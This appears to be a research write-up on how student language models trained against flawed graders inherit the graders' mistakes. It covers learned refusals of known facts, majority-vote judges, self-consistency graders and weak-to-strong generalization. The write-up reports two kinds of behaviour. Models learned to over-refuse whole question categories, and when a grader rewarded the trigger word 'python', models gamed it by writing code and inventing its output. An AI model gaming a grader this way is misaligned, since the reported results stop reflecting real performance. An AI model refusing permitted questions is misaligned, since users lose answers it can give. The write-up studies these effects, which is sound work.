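| Grader's mistakes | Share of the effect that carried over |
|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted by hash | 0.01 |
| Right answers rejected on questions chosen by hash | −0.05 |
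| Wrong answers accepted by one judge but not by others | 0.09 |
| Rejections copied from a judge | 0.26 |
| Long wrong answers accepted | 0.67 |
| Right answers rejected for particular types of question | 0.77–0.87 |

The student learns the judge's mistakes when it can recognise the pattern in them from the question or from its own answer. It can easily tell that an answer is long or that a question asks for a capital, but nothing it can detect predicts a hash.

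### Why the student goes further than its judge

At its strictest threshold, the OLMo judge rejected 84% of the former-state capitals that Llama got right and 46% of the present-day ones. After training with this judge, Llama refused to give 89% of the former-state capitals it had known but only 5% of the present-day ones. The reward partly explains why the gap is wider for Llama than for the judge. If a student can only tell whether a question is about a former or a present-day state, the average reward for a right answer is 0.16 for former states and 0.54 for present-day ones. Refusing gives a reward of 0.5, so the student does best to withhold every right answer about former states and give every one about present-day states.

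The same policy agrees with the judge as often as a copy with so little information can, but it reproduces few of the judge's individual verdicts. If each refusal counts as a prediction that the judge would reject the answer, Llama agreed with the OLMo judge on about 56% of the present-day capitals, compared with 54% for always predicting acceptance. With the Qwen judge, Llama learned the usual verdict on former-state capitals but almost none of the exceptions, refusing 95% of those the judge would have accepted.

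Average reward can't explain all the results. Llama refused 85% of the new former-state capitals even when the grader accepted eight of the twelve answers. Yue and Vance tested a rule based on expected reward, with no constants fitted to the data, but it failed to explain the differences between judges. A strict grader also rejects many other right answers, which may lead a student to refuse a category that it would otherwise keep.

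Adding judges did not help, because they tended to reject the same answers. A majority vote of all five, set to the same strictness, rejected ten or eleven of the twelve training answers, depending on the student. Qwen then refused 85% of the former-state capitals it had known and Llama refused 95%. Voting does not remove a mistake that the judges share, and neither does averaging an ensemble of reward models that share one.

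### What a grader's knowledge adds

Yue and Vance tested whether a grader that has the correct answers can teach a student which of its own answers are reliable. They compared trained students with a simple rule applied to the untrained student. The rule samples 32 answers to each question and refuses the questions on which the samples agree least, matching the number of questions the trained student refuses. They measured performance by recomputing the reward with the true answers, on a scale from 0 to 100.

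Students trained with the answer key scored 0.8 points below this rule on average. Those trained with Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the judge scored 0.3 points above it, and those whose judge could see the reference answer scored 1.0 points above it. Both of these gains were within the margin of error. From individual questions, Yue and Vance estimate that a grader's knowledge corrected about one new answer in a hundred. Reinforcement can only choose among answers that the student already produces, and a verdict on one fact gives little information about an unrelated one.

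They therefore tried a grader with no knowledge beyond the student's own. Before training, they sampled 32 answers to each question from the student. If at least 20 agreed, the grader rewarded only that answer. Otherwise it rewarded only "I don't know". Students trained with this grader scored 0.2 points below those trained with the answer key (95% confidence interval from 1.1 below to 0.7 above). Qwen refused to answer 9% of the questions about former-state capitals it had known, and Llama 11%, compared with 82% and 98% under the strict Qwen judge. Students can therefore learn to say "I don't know" without abandoning the category.

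Training a student on its own vote fails when the student is confidently wrong. On TriviaQA, answers that 20 to 25 of Qwen's samples agreed on were right only 47% of the time, and the student trained on its own vote scored 3.4 points below one trained with the key. Requiring 27 matching samples closed the gap, but finding the right number takes some labelled questions. Better graders still helped somewhat. Sonnet's students scored 2.0 points above those trained on their own vote, and students of the judge with the reference scored 3.1 points above them.

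### Limits of the experiment

The students are small by current standards, and their answers were only a few words long. When Yue and Vance repeated the main measurements with three smaller students, the patterns in the judge's rejections carried over more weakly. The finding that students keep their knowledge also depends on the KL penalty. Without it, 22–94% of their answers to new questions changed, and accuracy fell by about half in two Llama runs with a lenient judge. Most comparisons rest on two to six runs. The researchers confirmed the loss of a second category, questions asking what country a place is in, but those questions came from the same collection as the first category.

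The researchers tried one other task, and the result was inconclusive. Two untrained students answered 1,200 harmless and 500 harmful requests in ten categories, and two judges scored the replies. The judges' rejections of harmless replies were not concentrated in any category, so a student had no pattern to learn, and the researchers trained no models. It is still unknown whether training against a safety judge that is slightly too strict about, say, medical questions would make a model refuse nearly all of them.

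Results from another task show that the effect of a pattern in a grader's mistakes depends on how the student can respond to it. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on sums of decimal numbers and added mistakes to an otherwise perfect grader. When the grader rejected correct answers written in a common mathematical format, the models switched formats and eventually did about as well as with a perfect grader. A student asked about the Roman Empire can't avoid the judge's bias in this way, and it earns half a point for refusing.

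Accepting answers that fit a pattern did lasting harm. When the grader accepted anything containing the word "Certainly", the models' accuracy stopped improving too early. When the word was "python", the models began writing code and inventing its output, and accuracy fell almost to zero. A model can use a trigger word on every question, unlike an answer accepted by hash. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such experiments, likewise reports that acceptances a model can exploit cause a plateau or collapse. It also reports that random errors mostly delay learning, although they can lower final performance when training is short and includes a KL penalty.

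### Strong students with weak supervisors

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI studied a related question in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), using ordinary training on labels instead of reinforcement. They trained large language models on labels produced by much smaller ones. They wanted the student to outperform its supervisor, so a faithful copy counted as a failure. They measured success by the share of the performance gap recovered, which is 0 if the student does no better than its supervisor and 1 if it does as well as the same model trained on correct labels. GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap on language tasks when supervised by a GPT-2-level model. When the task was to predict human preferences between chatbot replies, students usually recovered only about a tenth.

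Burns and colleagues found that students' agreement with their supervisor was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy, which means the students had copied some of its mistakes. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data, as it began to fit the supervisor's mistakes. Larger students still repeated fewer of these mistakes than smaller ones despite having more capacity to fit them, much like the image classifiers that failed to match their teachers.

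Burns and colleagues also varied the kind of mistake while keeping the labels' accuracy the same. When they flipped labels at random, students could become far more accurate than the labels. When the supervisor used a subset of the features available to the student, its mistakes were easy to reproduce and the student barely improved on it. Students overfit much faster to flipped labels on the longest inputs than to a weak model's ordinary mistakes. In the most extreme test, they added the supervisor's label to each question so that a student could copy it directly. Students then recovered 0.2% of the gap on average, compared with about 20% on the original tasks. As in Yue and Vance's results, whether a student inherits a pattern depends on how easy the pattern is to recognise.

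Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, make this precise for students that are linear models trained with squared error. They split the supervisor's error into a part the student can represent and a part it can't. In the simplest case, the student inherits all of the first part and none of the second, so its error is

A + (the part it can represent),

where A is the error it would have even with correct labels. Suppose A is 2 and the supervisor's error is 5. If the student can represent only 1 of the 5, its error is 3 and it outperforms the supervisor. If it can represent 4, its error is 6 and it does worse. The supervisor is equally accurate in both cases. Li and Cai prove that unlabelled data can't in general distinguish such cases, so a developer needs some correct labels to know whether the student has improved on its supervisor. Their theory excludes the usual way of fine-tuning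 a language model, which is not linear.

Later methods try to prevent the student from copying mistakes. *Trust Functions* (2026) describes training the student only on the weak model's labels that a filter predicts are correct. The filter uses the weak model's internal activations, so it can't be used with an opaque grader. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* reports that two people spent seven days on existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap between two small Qwen models, while a team of Claude agents reached 97% after five more days. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* adds that the gains vanished in production.
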